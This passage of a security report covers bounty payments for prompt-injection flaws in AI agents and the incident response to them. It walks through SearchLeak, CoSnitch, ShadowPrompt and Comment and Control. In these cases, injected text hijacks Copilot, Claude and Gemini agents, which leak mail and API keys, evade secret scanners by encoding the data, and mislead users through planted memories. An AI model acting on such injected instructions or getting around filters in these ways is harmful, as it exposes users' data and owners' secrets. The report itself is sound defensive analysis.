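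The same advisory combines two missing controls and credits two researchers, Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security, without specifying which weakness each reported or how Google divided any reward. Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE* dates Pillar's first report to 16 April 2026 and its full demonstration against Gemini CLI to 20 April, four days before the advisory. If the two teams had found the same weakness, a strict first-reporter rule would have forced Google to choose between a partial report and a later but more complete one.

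There is a strong case for paying for each working attack anyway. Each of Meged's methods exposed real secrets, and Anthropic had to stop each one. He also told Help Net Security that the patches showed him where to look next. A company wants honest researchers to study patches this way, because attackers can read them too. If Anthropic had paid once for the whole design problem, Meged would have had little reason to test the next patch.

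Paying per bypass has a drawback that Meged doesn't mention. A researcher who understands the cause that several bypasses share can earn more by reporting them one at a time than by explaining the cause at the start. Nothing suggests that Meged did this.

The company can keep the payment and avoid the false signal by tracking individual bypasses separately from the design weakness they share. It pays for each bypass of a different control and closes that report when the patch works. It also keeps one case open for the shared weakness, with its own owner, and links every related report to it. A bonus for identifying the shared cause would remove most of a researcher's reason to withhold it. Two bypasses of the same component within a few months would be a sensible trigger for a design review. Meged's criticism then applies only if the company leaves the design case unaddressed.

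### What Google pays

Google's AI programme has eight reward categories, and the amount paid in each depends on the product's tier. Infosecurity Magazine lists Search, Gemini Apps and the main Workspace applications, such as Gmail and Drive, as flagship products. The two lower tiers are "standard" and "other".

SecurityWeek puts the maximum for rogue actions, the most serious category, at $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one. Google pays up to $15,000 for attacks that steal sensitive data in either of those tiers, and up to $10,000 in the "other" tier. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* gives a much lower maximum of $5,000 for phishing enablement or model theft. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* gives the same limit for context manipulation, the category that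 seems to cover poisoned memory.

The choice of category can therefore matter more than the choice of product. The comment attack on YouTube's Ask Studio would have earned at most $5,000 as phishing enablement, when it only changed the assistant's words. Once it sent a video title to an outside server, the maximum for data theft would have been at least $10,000, whichever tier Ask Studio belongs to. (Google rejected both versions.)

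Extra payments for novelty and report quality can raise the top reward to $30,000, according to TechRadar. That maximum fits a novelty bonus of $5,000 and a multiplier of 1.2 for an excellent report, if Google adds the bonus first:

$$(20{,}000 + 5{,}000) \times 1.2 = 30{,}000$$

Multiplying first and then adding the bonus would give only $29,000. On the same assumptions, an excellent, novel report of the invoice theft in a flagship product would earn $(15{,}000 + 5{,}000) \times 1.2 = \$24{,}000$. Without the novelty bonus, it would earn $18,000.

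A quality multiplier is especially useful for prompt injection because a full record of trials, failures and comparison runs can save a triager hours. The novelty bonus fits the lesson from He and colleagues, provided the judges reward new techniques rather than new wording.

### The same theft at other programmes

HackerOne's guide lists three sets of bounty amounts and recommends the higher minimums for products that have already been tested extensively or need a complicated setup.

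| Severity | Basic minimum | Tested or complex product | Example table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $200 | $500 | $500 |
| Medium | $750 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| High | $2,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Critical | $5,000 | $10,000 | $7,000 |

The guide isn't consistent about data theft. It advises owners to put injections that expose private data at "higher payout levels", but the invoice theft would probably count as Medium in its example table. An owner who copied the table unchanged would offer $1,500, while one who followed the advice might offer $5,000 or $7,000.

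0DIN prices attacks by what they do. It pays $1,000–$5,000 for a read violation, $2,500–$7,500 for a write and $5,000–$15,000 for an execution. The invoice theft is clearly a read. It could also count as an execution, because 0DIN includes actions on third-party systems in that category and the assistant used an outside mail service. The researcher would have good reason to argue for execution, since the lowest payment for an execution equals the highest for a read.

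OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500 for serious, consistently reproducible issues, according to SecurityWeek's earlier report.

Anthropic's policy has no general payment table. Its only fixed amounts are two discretionary payments of $100, one for reports that lead Anthropic to describe a risk in its documentation and one for flaws that a third party fixes. It also treats flaws in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, as non-core unless the researcher shows an effect on a core asset. That may help explain some low rewards, such as the $100 for the Comment and Control attack, which scored 9.4 on CVSS.

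The invoice theft would probably fall within these ranges:

| Programme | Likely category | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Sensitive data exfiltration, flagship product | Up to $15,000 before bonuses |
| 0DIN | Read violation | $1,000–$5,000 |
| 0DIN | Execute violation, if it accepts that reading | $5,000–$15,000 |
| OpenAI | Third-party injection | Up to $7,500 |
| HackerOne's guide | Medium | $750 basic minimum |

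The highest figure is 20 times the lowest, though some are maximums and HackerOne's is a minimum. The programmes also cover different products, so nobody could collect all these payments for one flaw. But 0DIN creates some competition, because a researcher may take a Copilot injection there if Microsoft declines it or offers less.

For the mail assistant, HackerOne's basic minimums are a reasonable start, applied to the owner's own severity levels. The theft would then earn $5,000, because the four-level scale rates it Critical. The owner should move to the higher table once simple attacks stop working, since each new finding will take more effort. It should also publish the amounts with one example at each level, so researchers can tell whether a week of work might earn $100 or $5,000.

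### What the published totals can show

Google has released more results than most companies. In the first year of its AI rewards, it received over 140 reports, about one in six of which led to a change, and paid more than $50,000, or roughly $360 per report. If Google paid only for the 23 or so reports that led to changes, the average payment was about $2,200, but it hasn't said whether it did.

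Google paid far more at the Tokyo event in April 2025, spending over $400,000 on 70-plus reports, or around $5,700 each. By October 2025 it had paid over $430,000 in total for AI reports. Payments for the event and the first year alone add up to more than $450,000, so the three figures probably don't cover the same reports. Google may have paid for some of the event's findings through other programmes.

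Factors other than how dangerous the reports were may help explain why the average reward in Tokyo was 16 times as high. Google invited the participants, and it had begun to connect its models to more of its products. Rewards at its 2025 events also varied by subject. The cloud event in June paid $1.6 million for 130 reports, or about $12,300 per report, while a general event in Las Vegas paid about $4,900 per report.

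None of these figures measures how much safer the products became. A payment reflects what the company thought a finding was worth, and a mitigation shows that engineers changed something. Meged's three rounds show that a patch can work as intended and still leave the secrets accessible. Rising totals could mean that the products have more flaws, that more people are looking for them or that the company pays more per finding. The totals also leave out how many flaws remain and how many hours researchers spent without finding anything.

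Duplicates can help with the first of those gaps. Suppose the mail assistant's owner asks two teams to test the same release without talking to each other. One finds $n_1$ missing controls, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ of them appear on both lists. Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap, and the same formula gives an estimate of the total number of missing controls:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

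If the teams find 12 and 10 flaws, with 6 in common, the estimate is 20 in total. Together they have found 16, which leaves about 4 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy flaws. The estimate applies only to that release, and it depends on a good duplicate rule. If the owner counted every wording as a separate flaw, the two lists would hardly overlap and the formula would give a huge number of undiscovered flaws, most of them rewordings of the same few attacks.

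## Responding to a confirmed injection

Once a triager has confirmed an injection in the mail assistant, its owner has to stop the attack from working, find out whether anyone has already used it, clean up what it left behind and choose a lasting fix. These jobs remain even if the researcher has already been paid. Their order depends partly on how the company learned of the flaw.

### A researcher's report or an attack on real users

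If a researcher reports the invoice theft, the owner already has the hostile email, the steps to repeat the attack and a test account containing invented invoices. Nobody seems to be stealing real files, so engineers can spend half an hour copying evidence before they change anything.

The first sign of an injection may be a phone call from a customer because a stranger has quoted figures from a private invoice. At that point the owner may not know which email carried the instructions, how many users received it or whether files are still leaking. The Cloud Security Alliance, a US non-profit, gives the example of a company discovering that an injection has worked against its live assistant for the past three weeks. It says most security teams have a mature plan for ransomware, but very few have a written one for prompt injection.

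Slides on NIST's website give a working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident as any event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, and they list prompt injection as an example. Under that definition, a researcher's report is arguably an incident from the first day, because anyone else who found the flaw could use it on a real customer. The owner should treat the report as a possible attack until a search of the logs suggests otherwise.

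The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre tells responders to ask whether the incident is still going on and whether the agent has broad permissions. If both answers are yes, containment can't wait for a full investigation.

### Evidence of criminal use

In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported on 13 August that criminals were developing indirect injection tools to target AI agents. This is evidence of intent, but it doesn't establish how many people have lost anything. Microsoft's research on memory poisoning showed that ordinary businesses already plant instructions in strangers' AI assistants.

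Two of the best-documented Copilot flaws of 2026, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, have no known victims. Microsoft's advisories list both as not exploited, and Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) also reports no evidence of real attacks.

That is only moderately reassuring. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* quotes Microsoft's warning that such attacks may leave "little or no obvious trace" and can go unnoticed without proper logging. In CoSnitch, the request that carried the stolen data looked like any other request Copilot makes to fetch a web page. Microsoft can see more than its customers because it runs Copilot's servers, but its advisories don't describe what it searched.

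Other people may also find a flaw before the company fixes it. Microsoft credited three people with finding CoSnitch: one of its employees, one from Varonis and one with no listed employer. The advisory doesn't show whether they worked separately, but if they did, a criminal could have found it too.

### Containing the attack

The quickest reliable step is to remove something the attack depends on. The owner can disable a tool, disconnect a connector (the link between the assistant and an outside service such as the file store) or close the channel through which data leaves. If the right switches already exist, this takes minutes and works regardless of how the hostile text is worded. Changing the model takes longer, and the team would need many trials to learn whether the change had worked.

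For the invoice theft, the owner should first block outgoing mail to addresses the user has never written to, which still lets users read summaries and search their files. Disconnecting only the file store would protect the invoices but leave the inbox, which may hold passwords and contracts, open to the same attack. The owner should also stop the app from loading link previews and outside images, because Chloe's version of the theft worked without sending mail.

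The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry project under the standards body OASIS, suggests different containment for different designs:

| System | Suggested containment |
|---|---|
| Model alone | Check inputs, filter content, lower the temperature |
| Model with memory | Reset the memory, isolate sessions, purge conversation history |
| Model that retrieves documents | Quarantine the data source, check what the search returns |
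| Agent | Disable tools, tighten authorisation, check for excess permissions |

The mail assistant has memory, retrieves documents and uses tools, so most of the table applies. Lowering the temperature is the weakest suggestion because it makes the model's responses more alike, which could turn an attack that works 60% of the time into one that never works or one that always does.

Published guidance differs on what to do first. Microsoft tells responders to keep prioritising containment, while the Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment. The owner can mostly resolve this conflict by asking whether a containment step would destroy evidence. Blocking outgoing mail destroys no evidence, so it should come first. Resetting the assistant's memory or purging its history could erase the only record of the attack, so engineers should make copies before doing either.

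OWASP's guide to AI incidents, as PointGuard AI's *Responding to AI Security Incidents* summarises it, recommends isolating compromised agents or plugins and limiting access to data. It also recommends two steps that need more caution with prompt injection:

- **Rolling back to an earlier model.** This helps if a recent update caused the weakness. Otherwise it may make matters worse, because newer models often resist better, as Gemini 3 Pro did in the tests by Dziemian and colleagues.
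- **"Safe mode" prompts**, which tell the model to behave more cautiously during the investigation. These are more text in the same sequence as the attacker's text, so they can only supplement a disabled tool.

NIST's SP 800-61 is a general guide to incident response and isn't specific to AI. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, its 2025 revision replaced the sequence of phases with six broad functions, from governing to recovering. The guide suits an organisation that already has a response plan and needs to fit AI into it. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published for an event in May, a speaker keeps the older phases but argues that each needs rethinking when the target is a model or an agent.

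The coalition also offers a sample playbook for prompt injection, in which the response depends on where the injected text came from. If it came from the user, the team quarantines the session. If it came from a web page, the team filters or re-ranks the retrieved content. If it came from the agent's own configuration, the team disables the agent.

Filtering the content is too narrow a fix for the mail assistant, because it would remove one hostile email but the assistant could still follow instructions in the next one. The sample playbook also ends once the team has raised an alert and logged the incident, so an owner who adopts it should add steps for copying evidence, searching old logs, replacing credentials and retesting.

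Someone on call must have the authority to switch off outgoing mail without waiting for a meeting. In the coalition's example division of roles, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and an engineer does the work after consulting the legal team. Blocking one tool is a much smaller step, and the owner can approve it in advance.

### Saving evidence and finding other victims

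Engineers may never see the same attack behave the same way twice, so they need a record of the original session. For each affected session they should save:

- the email or document the assistant retrieved, with its hidden text and formatting
- the system prompt, the user's request and the model's raw output
- every tool call, with its arguments and result
- the model version and the harness version
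- the permissions, connectors and saved memories at the time

The Coalition for Secure AI's suggested log fields include most of these, along with timestamps and a session identifier that ties the records together. The list has no field for permission settings, although the Coalition separately recommends logging authorisation events. The owner should add one, because without it engineers may be unable to tell whether the user had allowed the assistant to send files or the harness had failed to check.

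Logging has to be in place before the attack. In a scenario that Help Net Security describes, a finance analyst opens a link to a trusted news site and asks the assistant for a summary. The end of the address contains hidden instructions, which the assistant adds to its prompt. Browsers don't send that part of an address to the website, so the site's logs would show an ordinary visit, and the assistant's prompt log might be the only record of the attack.

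Investigators should be careful with their own AI tools. An analyst who asks an assistant to summarise a hostile email may set off the injection again, this time with the analyst's permissions. The coalition warns that attackers can target AI forensic tools and suggests running them in an isolated environment.

The search for other victims should look for the same path, not the same wording. A search for the text of the hostile email finds only copies of that email. For the invoice theft, engineers should look for sessions in which the assistant

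1. read a message from outside the user's organisation,
2. then searched or opened a file, and
3. then sent something to an address the user had never written to.

Some of these sessions will be legitimate, because users do ask the assistant to send invoices to new suppliers. The strongest sign of an attack is that the user made no request at all.

Searching the content of outgoing data is an unreliable way to detect theft. In CoSnitch, the researchers had Copilot encode the stolen text before sending it, which according to Varonis helps it get past filters that scan for passwords and keys. A search for cases where Copilot read Gmail and then fetched an unfamiliar address might have caught this, even though a search of outgoing requests for the word "password" would have missed it.

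The team should extend the search to related entry points and products. Taler found that a link could carry instructions into Microsoft's consumer Copilot, and was surprised when the same method worked on the enterprise version, which was supposed to have additional safeguards. The mail assistant's owner should check PDF attachments and calendar invitations, as well as any other product that shares the harness.

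The log search should also go back to the day the assistant first had both file search and outgoing mail, because the flaw has existed since then. If the owner deletes logs after 90 days and the flaw is a year old, the search covers only the most recent quarter of that time. The case record should state how far back the search went, so that later readers don't take an empty result as proof that there were no victims.

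### Credentials, memories and indexed documents

An injection can expose credentials the assistant holds, such as the access token for the user's file store, and credentials that appear in the messages and files it reads. In the invoice theft, the attacker never receives the token, because the assistant does the searching. Replacing the token is a sensible precaution, but it won't protect a password contained in a stolen email.

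The exposed data often includes credentials. In its CoSnitch tests, Varonis got Copilot to retrieve an email with a password written out in full. Taler lists security codes and password reset links among the things SearchLeak could have taken from a mailbox. A one-time code expires within minutes, but the attacker may have used it before then, so the owner should also check the affected accounts for unfamiliar sign-ins.

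The team should replace every credential that left the system. If it can't tell from the logs which credentials left, it should replace every credential the assistant read during the attack.

Changing passwords doesn't remove instructions that an injection has planted in an assistant's memory. The third flaw in CoSnitch allowed a web page to write instructions into Copilot's permanent memory when the user asked Copilot to summarise the page. According to Varonis, those instructions survived password changes, session revocation and device re-enrolment, and remained until the user found and deleted them in the memory settings. In one demonstration, a planted memory made Copilot tell the user that a known vulnerability posed no risk.

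Microsoft fixed CoSnitch on its own servers and says that customers need to take no action. Customers don't need to do anything to fix the flaw itself, but a patch that stops web pages from planting new memories doesn't necessarily remove old ones. Neither company has said whether Microsoft looked for memories planted before the fix. If nobody exploited the flaw, there was nothing to remove, but a cautious user could still check their saved memories.

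When an agent's memory has been poisoned, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends suspending access to the affected part, saving a snapshot, confirming which entries are malicious and then deleting or relabelling them. If the entries changed how the agent plans its work, the team may have to reset the agent's state.

An injection may harm someone other than the person whose session the attacker used. The coalition describes research on a memory attack called MINJA, in which an attacker with only ordinary user access got agents to save false reasoning. The agents later applied that reasoning to other people's questions, and a medical agent gave a faulty rationale for treatment. If several users share a memory, the team has to check all of it.

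Documents need similar treatment, because a system that searches them usually keeps an index of processed copies. Deleting the hostile email from the inbox may leave a copy in the index, where the assistant can find it again. The team should remove the indexed copy, rebuild that part of the index and confirm that a search no longer returns the email. The coalition also advises tracking whether user input enters training data, so that a company can exclude hostile text before training the next model.

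Removing the effects of a confirmed injection is far easier if the harness records which email or web page led to each saved memory. The owner can then delete every memory that came from the hostile one. Without that record, someone has to read the memories one at a time and guess which ones to delete.

### SearchLeak as a chain

SearchLeak, the one-click flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, combined three weaknesses. Taler explains each one:

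- **The link parameter.** A link to Copilot's search page can contain a query. Copilot treated the query as instructions, so a link could tell it to search the victim's mail and place what it found in the address of an image.
- **Early rendering.** Microsoft's safeguard turned any HTML in Copilot's answer into plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived and requested the image before the safeguard took effect.
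- **The permitted domain.** The page had a list of sites from which the browser could load images. The attacker's server wasn't on it, but Bing was. Bing's image search fetches pictures from addresses that people give it, so Bing's server contacted the attacker's server and passed on the stolen text in the address.

The attack needed all three, so a firm fix to any one of them would have stopped it. The fixes differ in what they would leave behind:

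| Possible fix | Weakness it removes | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Treat text in a link only as search terms | Link parameter | Instructions hidden in an email could still reach Copilot and use the other two weaknesses |
| Wait for the user to approve text from a link | Link parameter, if the user reads it | The same, plus users who approve without reading |
| Neutralise HTML as each piece arrives | Early rendering | A stranger's link could still make Copilot search the victim's mail |
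| Remove Bing from the permitted sites | Permitted domain | Any other permitted site that fetches addresses for its users |
| Train the model to keep mail out of image addresses | None with certainty | All three, for a wording that gets past the training |
| Block links that look suspicious | None with certainty | All three, for a link in an unfamiliar form |

Neutralising HTML as it arrives is probably the best single defence against this theft. It works whether the instructions come from a link, a document or, as in EchoLeak, an email. Taler also recommends it, along with a review of permitted sites that fetch URLs for users. But Copilot would still follow instructions in a stranger's link, and the next researcher would look for another way to get the data out.

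They would have a good chance of finding one. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on a security blog, describes attacks on Microsoft's Copilot products that got data out through an HTML preview. The author reported them in 2025, and Microsoft has since patched them. SearchLeak got data out through Bing, and CoSnitch did so through Copilot's ability to fetch web pages. Both attacks began with text in a link, so Microsoft would have gained more by closing that entry point across all its Copilot products than by closing each route out separately.

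Microsoft says it has "fully mitigated" SearchLeak but doesn't say how. In its advisory, it classifies the flaw as command injection, which fits the link parameter better than the other two weaknesses, but this classification is weak evidence of what Microsoft fixed. Customers know that this attack no longer works, but not which of the three weaknesses a future attack could still use.

### Two timelines: ShadowPrompt and CoSnitch

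ShadowPrompt was a flaw in Claude's Chrome extension, which had over 3 million users according to Koi, a firm that secures browser extensions. To support an introductory demonstration, the extension accepted prompts from any page on any claude.ai subdomain. One subdomain hosted CAPTCHA software from Arkose Labs, and an old version of that software let outsiders run code on the page. If a user visited a malicious website, the site could load the old version in an invisible frame and, with no further action from the user, send Claude a prompt that Claude treated as the user's own.

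Koi's timeline shows how the case unfolded:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2025 | Koi reports the flaw to Anthropic |
| 27 December | Anthropic confirms it |
| 15 January 2026 | Anthropic makes the extension accept prompts only from the exact address claude.ai |
| 18 January | Koi retests, and the attack fails |
| 27 January | Anthropic closes the report |
| 29 January | Anthropic reopens it, because older versions of the extension are still at risk |
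| 3 February | Arkose Labs receives a report about its software |
| 19 February | Arkose Labs fixes its flaw |
| 24 February | A full retest succeeds, and the case closes |

The main fix took 20 days and the whole case, including the reopening, took 60. An update to a browser extension protects only the people who install it, while the repair at Arkose Labs protected everyone at once. Anthropic could have asked for that repair in December, when it learned that the attack needed both flaws. An owner whose product runs on users' devices should ask on the first day what will protect people who don't update.

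CoSnitch took much longer to fix. Varonis reported it to Microsoft in December 2025 and says patches arrived on 18 August 2026, 230 to 260 days later. One click on a link made Copilot run an attacker's prompt, which kept running even if the victim closed the tab straight away. The prompt could then make Copilot read connected services such as Gmail and send the results to an outside server.

The comparison is less damning than it looks because Microsoft had more to fix. Anthropic had to correct one overly broad check, while Microsoft had to deal with automatic prompts, an outbound channel and a memory feature, each of which may have belonged to a different team. Microsoft also said in its 18 August advisory that the flaw "has already been fully mitigated", so some of the protection may have arrived earlier. Two cases are too few to show which company is generally faster.

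Eight months is still a long time for a flaw that could expose someone's mail after one click. If a complete fix will take that long, the owner should contain the worst part in the first week. In CoSnitch, that could have meant making Copilot wait for the user before it ran a prompt from a link. Neither company has said whether Microsoft did anything like this in the meantime.

According to TechRadar, Microsoft hasn't revealed its fix. The researchers had learned of a crucial link setting by questioning Copilot, so TechRadar speculates that Microsoft told Copilot not to explain its own safeguards. On its own, that would be a poor fix, because the setting would still work for anyone who already knew about it.

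### Fixes in the model, in filters and in the harness

An agent's harness contains plenty of ordinary code that decides what the agent may do, and Anthropic fixed ShadowPrompt by correcting such code in the extension. Microsoft argues that the root cause of an AI failure is "not a line of code" but a probability distribution shaped by training, context and user input. That fairly describes a chatbot that occasionally writes something harmful, but it fits attacks on agents less well.

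For the mail assistant, the owner has three places to put a fix:

| Place | Example | Effect on new wordings | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Train it on examples of the attack | Resists some of them | Slow, and a later update may undo it |
| Filter | Block emails that seem to contain hidden instructions | Catches those that resemble known attacks | Blocks some genuine mail |
| Harness | Ask the user before sending a file to a new address | Stops all of them on that path | Interrupts users and leaves other paths open |

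The effect of a harness fix doesn't depend on how the attacker words the injection. But the fix has to cover every path an attack could take, and a user who sees thirty confirmation requests a day will soon approve them without reading. The owner can reduce the number of requests by asking only when a file is going to a new address, and can make each request easier to check by showing the address and the file's name.

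A harness fix also protects only the path it covers. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported in July that Manifold Security had found another way into Claude's Chrome extension, months after Anthropic fixed ShadowPrompt. The extension waited for a click before running one of nine built-in tasks but never checked that the click came from a person. Any other extension could fake the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail or calendar. Anthropic's check on web addresses may have worked perfectly and still made no difference, because the fake click didn't pass through that check. Meged's successive attacks on Claude Code fit the same pattern.

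Training the model, by contrast, can help on paths nobody has thought of and in every product that uses the model, but it doesn't guarantee that any path is blocked. Some new attacks still worked on the models that He and colleagues retrained. A company that builds on somebody else's model usually can't retrain it.

Filters are most useful in the first few days. The owner can add one quickly to catch copies of the known attack, and the team can see from each blocked email that someone is still trying it. The team shouldn't close the case just because a filter is in place.

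### Retesting with new wordings

A harness fix is the easiest to check because engineers can test it without the model. They replace the model with a short script that always requests the forbidden action, as a completely hijacked assistant would. If the harness blocks the request to send the file, no injected text can get the file out by that route. The script should try every way the assistant can send data, including new messages, replies, forwards, calendar invitations and link previews.

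A fix in the model or a filter needs repeated trials. Suppose the team runs $n$ independent trials and the attack never works. If the true success rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no successes would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials with no success | Highest plausible success rate |
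|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 60 failures, the attack could therefore still work about one time in twenty. (The Wilson interval gives 6%, because it allows for error in both directions.)

The formula assumes independent trials. Suppose the team tests three wordings 20 times each, and each wording either always works or never does. The 60 runs then amount to three trials, and the highest plausible success rate is 63%. The team would learn much more about the fix by running 60 different wordings once each.

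Even then, the result applies only to the sort of attacks the team tried. A real attacker studies the fix and writes something to get past it. In CAISI's tests, attacks worked much better when they were tailored to one model. The new wordings should include different techniques, such as text that imitates a tool's output or claims that the task is already finished, and the people who write them should know how the fix works. The original researcher is a good person to ask, as Koi's retest of the Chrome extension showed.

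The team should also test the fix on ordinary emails. If a filter stops all 60 attacks but also blocks one in ten genuine invoice requests, users will soon ask for it to be switched off. Once the fix passes, the owner should keep all the attacks and ordinary emails and rerun the tests after every model update.

### The first three days for the mail assistant

The schedule below starts when a triager confirms the researcher's report of the invoice theft. The last column shows what changes if the owner already knows that someone is attacking real users.

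| Time | Response to the report | If an attack is under way |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 minutes | The triager opens one case and calls the incident lead. The lead blocks outgoing mail to new addresses and turns off link previews and outside images | The lead turns off all outgoing actions, for every user |
| 15–60 minutes | Engineers save the hostile email, prompts, tool calls, versions, permissions and memories, and suspend automatic deletion of logs | They do the same for each known victim, starting with the most recent |
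| 1–2 hours | Engineers rerun the theft using an email body, a PDF and a link preview to check that the block works | They also look for the same email in other inboxes and quarantine it |
| 2–6 hours | An analyst searches the logs for the same path, back to the day the assistant gained both tools | The analyst searches the last 24 hours first, then works backwards |
| 6–12 hours | The team removes the test email and any memories it created | The team replaces exposed credentials, deletes poisoned memories and rebuilds the affected part of the index |
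| 12–24 hours | Engineers build the confirmation step and test it with a script in place of the model | The same, with outgoing actions still off |
| 24–48 hours | Testers try 60 new wordings and a batch of ordinary emails, and the researcher retests | Testers include variations on the real attacker's emails |
| 48–72 hours | The owner restores outgoing mail for a small group of users, then for everyone | The owner waits until the log search is complete, then restores it more slowly |
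| Within two weeks | The team reviews what happened and gives each remaining job an owner and a deadline | The same |

The log search, two to six hours into the response, may show that someone has already used the reported injection in an attack. For example, the analyst might find three sessions from the previous month in which the assistant read an outside email, opened a contract and sent it to an unfamiliar address without the user asking it to. The lead should then switch to the last column immediately, turn off the remaining outgoing actions and call the company's lawyer, because legal deadlines for telling people may already be running.

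## Publishing the flaw and notifying those affected

After engineers fix an injection, the owner still has to decide whether to request a CVE, whether to publish an advisory (a public notice describing the flaw and what users should do about it), whom to contact directly and when the researcher may publish. Most of these decisions depend on where the fix takes effect, although the law sets some of the deadlines.

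### Who has to act on the fix

Microsoft issued a CVE for CoSnitch even though it had fixed the flaw on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. The record was worth publishing because security teams that read it can search their old logs and ask staff to check their saved memories.

Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a toolkit for building agents, runs on customers' own machines. According to the CVE record on GCVE, a crafted prompt could switch off human approval of shell commands in versions before 0.8.0. Amazon can't upgrade those machines itself, so customers who never hear of the flaw will stay exposed. Other fixes, such as Google's stricter folder-trust rule in Gemini CLI, require some customers to change their settings.

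A reasonable policy would be:

| Where the fix takes effect | CVE | Advisory | Direct notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's servers | For serious flaws | Gives the dates of exposure | People whose data an attacker reached |
| Software that customers install | Yes | Names the first safe version | Also customers on old versions, if the flaw is serious |
| Customers' own settings | Yes, if the default was unsafe | Gives the exact setting to change | Also customers who use the feature, if the flaw is serious |

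The mail assistant fits two rows because its new confirmation step runs on the owner's servers, while link previews load in the phone app, where a permanent fix reaches only people who update. The owner should publish one advisory that covers both and names the first safe version of the app.

### Whether an injection qualifies for a CVE

Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the CVE programme, describe a draft playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should receive CVE identifiers. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* is therefore only partly right that no established framework exists for disclosing flaws in AI agents. The working group that drafted the playbook thinks most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes the same position in its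 title. By that reasoning, the invoice theft would lead to a CVE for the mail assistant but not for the model inside it.

Some vendors already use the ordinary process. In February 2025 GitLab, which makes a software development platform, published CVE-2024-3303 for a prompt injection that could extract the contents of a private issue, according to GCVE. The CIRCL copy of the record credits a researcher who reported the flaw through GitLab's HackerOne bounty, and lists the affected versions so customers could tell whether they needed to upgrade.

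The CVE Program recommends an identifier for any public disclosure that meets its criteria, whatever the severity. It also asks for the record to include the relevant configurations and deployment dependencies. These details matter a great deal for prompt injections, because a customer's exposure often depends on which tools they have connected.

A vendor can't always prevent a CVE by declining to request one. The CVE Program authorises many organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), to assign identifiers, and some of these are CNAs of last resort, which cover products that no other CNA covers. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* allows a CNA of last resort to skip notifying a supplier that isn't a CNA. A small company that ignores a report might therefore first hear of the CVE from a customer.

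Most records also name the type of weakness, using a public catalogue called CWE. Prompt injection is CWE-1427. According to MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a product has this weakness when it builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish user input from the developer's directives.

CWE-1427 fits indirect injection less well than its name suggests. According to the mapping guidance on CIRCL, a different weakness may be the root cause when the prompt draws on third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, or when the problem is a jailbreak. GitLab and Amazon used CWE-1427 anyway. Amazon's flaw could equally count as a faulty approval step, since the model could turn that step off. For the invoice theft, the owner could list CWE-1427 along with CWE-862 (missing authorisation), which is closer to what the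 engineers fixed.

### Comment and Control

On GitHub, a stranger can propose a change to a public project's code (a pull request) or report a problem with it (an issue). Many projects have AI agents that read this text automatically, on a machine that holds the project's passwords and API keys. In *Comment And Control*, Guan (2026) describes using such text to extract secrets from agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Researchers from Johns Hopkins University helped him extend the attack to the Google and GitHub agents.

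Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. It inserted the pull request's title directly into its prompt, and the agent's process inherited every secret in its environment. Guan put instructions in a title, and the agent ran his commands and posted the keys in a public comment as a "security finding". Lyons (2026) points out in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that an attacker could then restore an innocent title, close the pull request and delete the comment. Google's Gemini CLI Action published its own API key after the researchers added a fake section of trusted content to an issue.

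GitHub's Copilot Agent was harder to attack because GitHub had added three defences around the model, and Guan got past each of them:

- A filter removed secrets from the process that ran commands, but that process could still read them from its parent.
- A scanner looked for secrets in the agent's output by their usual prefixes, which simple encoding disguised.
- A firewall limited outgoing connections but had to allow GitHub itself, so the agent could publish the encoded secrets in a pull request.

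This version needed a person to assign the issue to Copilot. That person would not have seen the instructions, because they were in a kind of comment that GitHub doesn't display.

All three vendors paid:

| Agent | Payment | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Accepted the report |
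| Copilot Agent | $500 | Called it a known "architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions |

The Next Web describes Google's payment as undisclosed, but the $1,337 figure comes from Guan's own account, and Lyons and Techzine report the same amount. Guan also confirms that Anthropic raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4. (In CVSS 3.1, a remote attack with high losses of confidentiality and integrity and a low loss of availability can score 9.4.)

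According to Lyons, none of the vendors assigned a CVE or published an advisory, and none answered her questions. The only evidence of their reasons is what they told Guan and wrote in their documentation. Anthropic said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Its documentation now limits the tool to trusted pull requests and recommends that project maintainers approve outsiders' requests before any automated job runs.

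A vendor may reasonably restrict what its tool is for, but people who installed this tool before Anthropic updated the documentation in November 2025 had little reason to reread it. A flaw that Anthropic itself scored as critical deserved a more visible warning.

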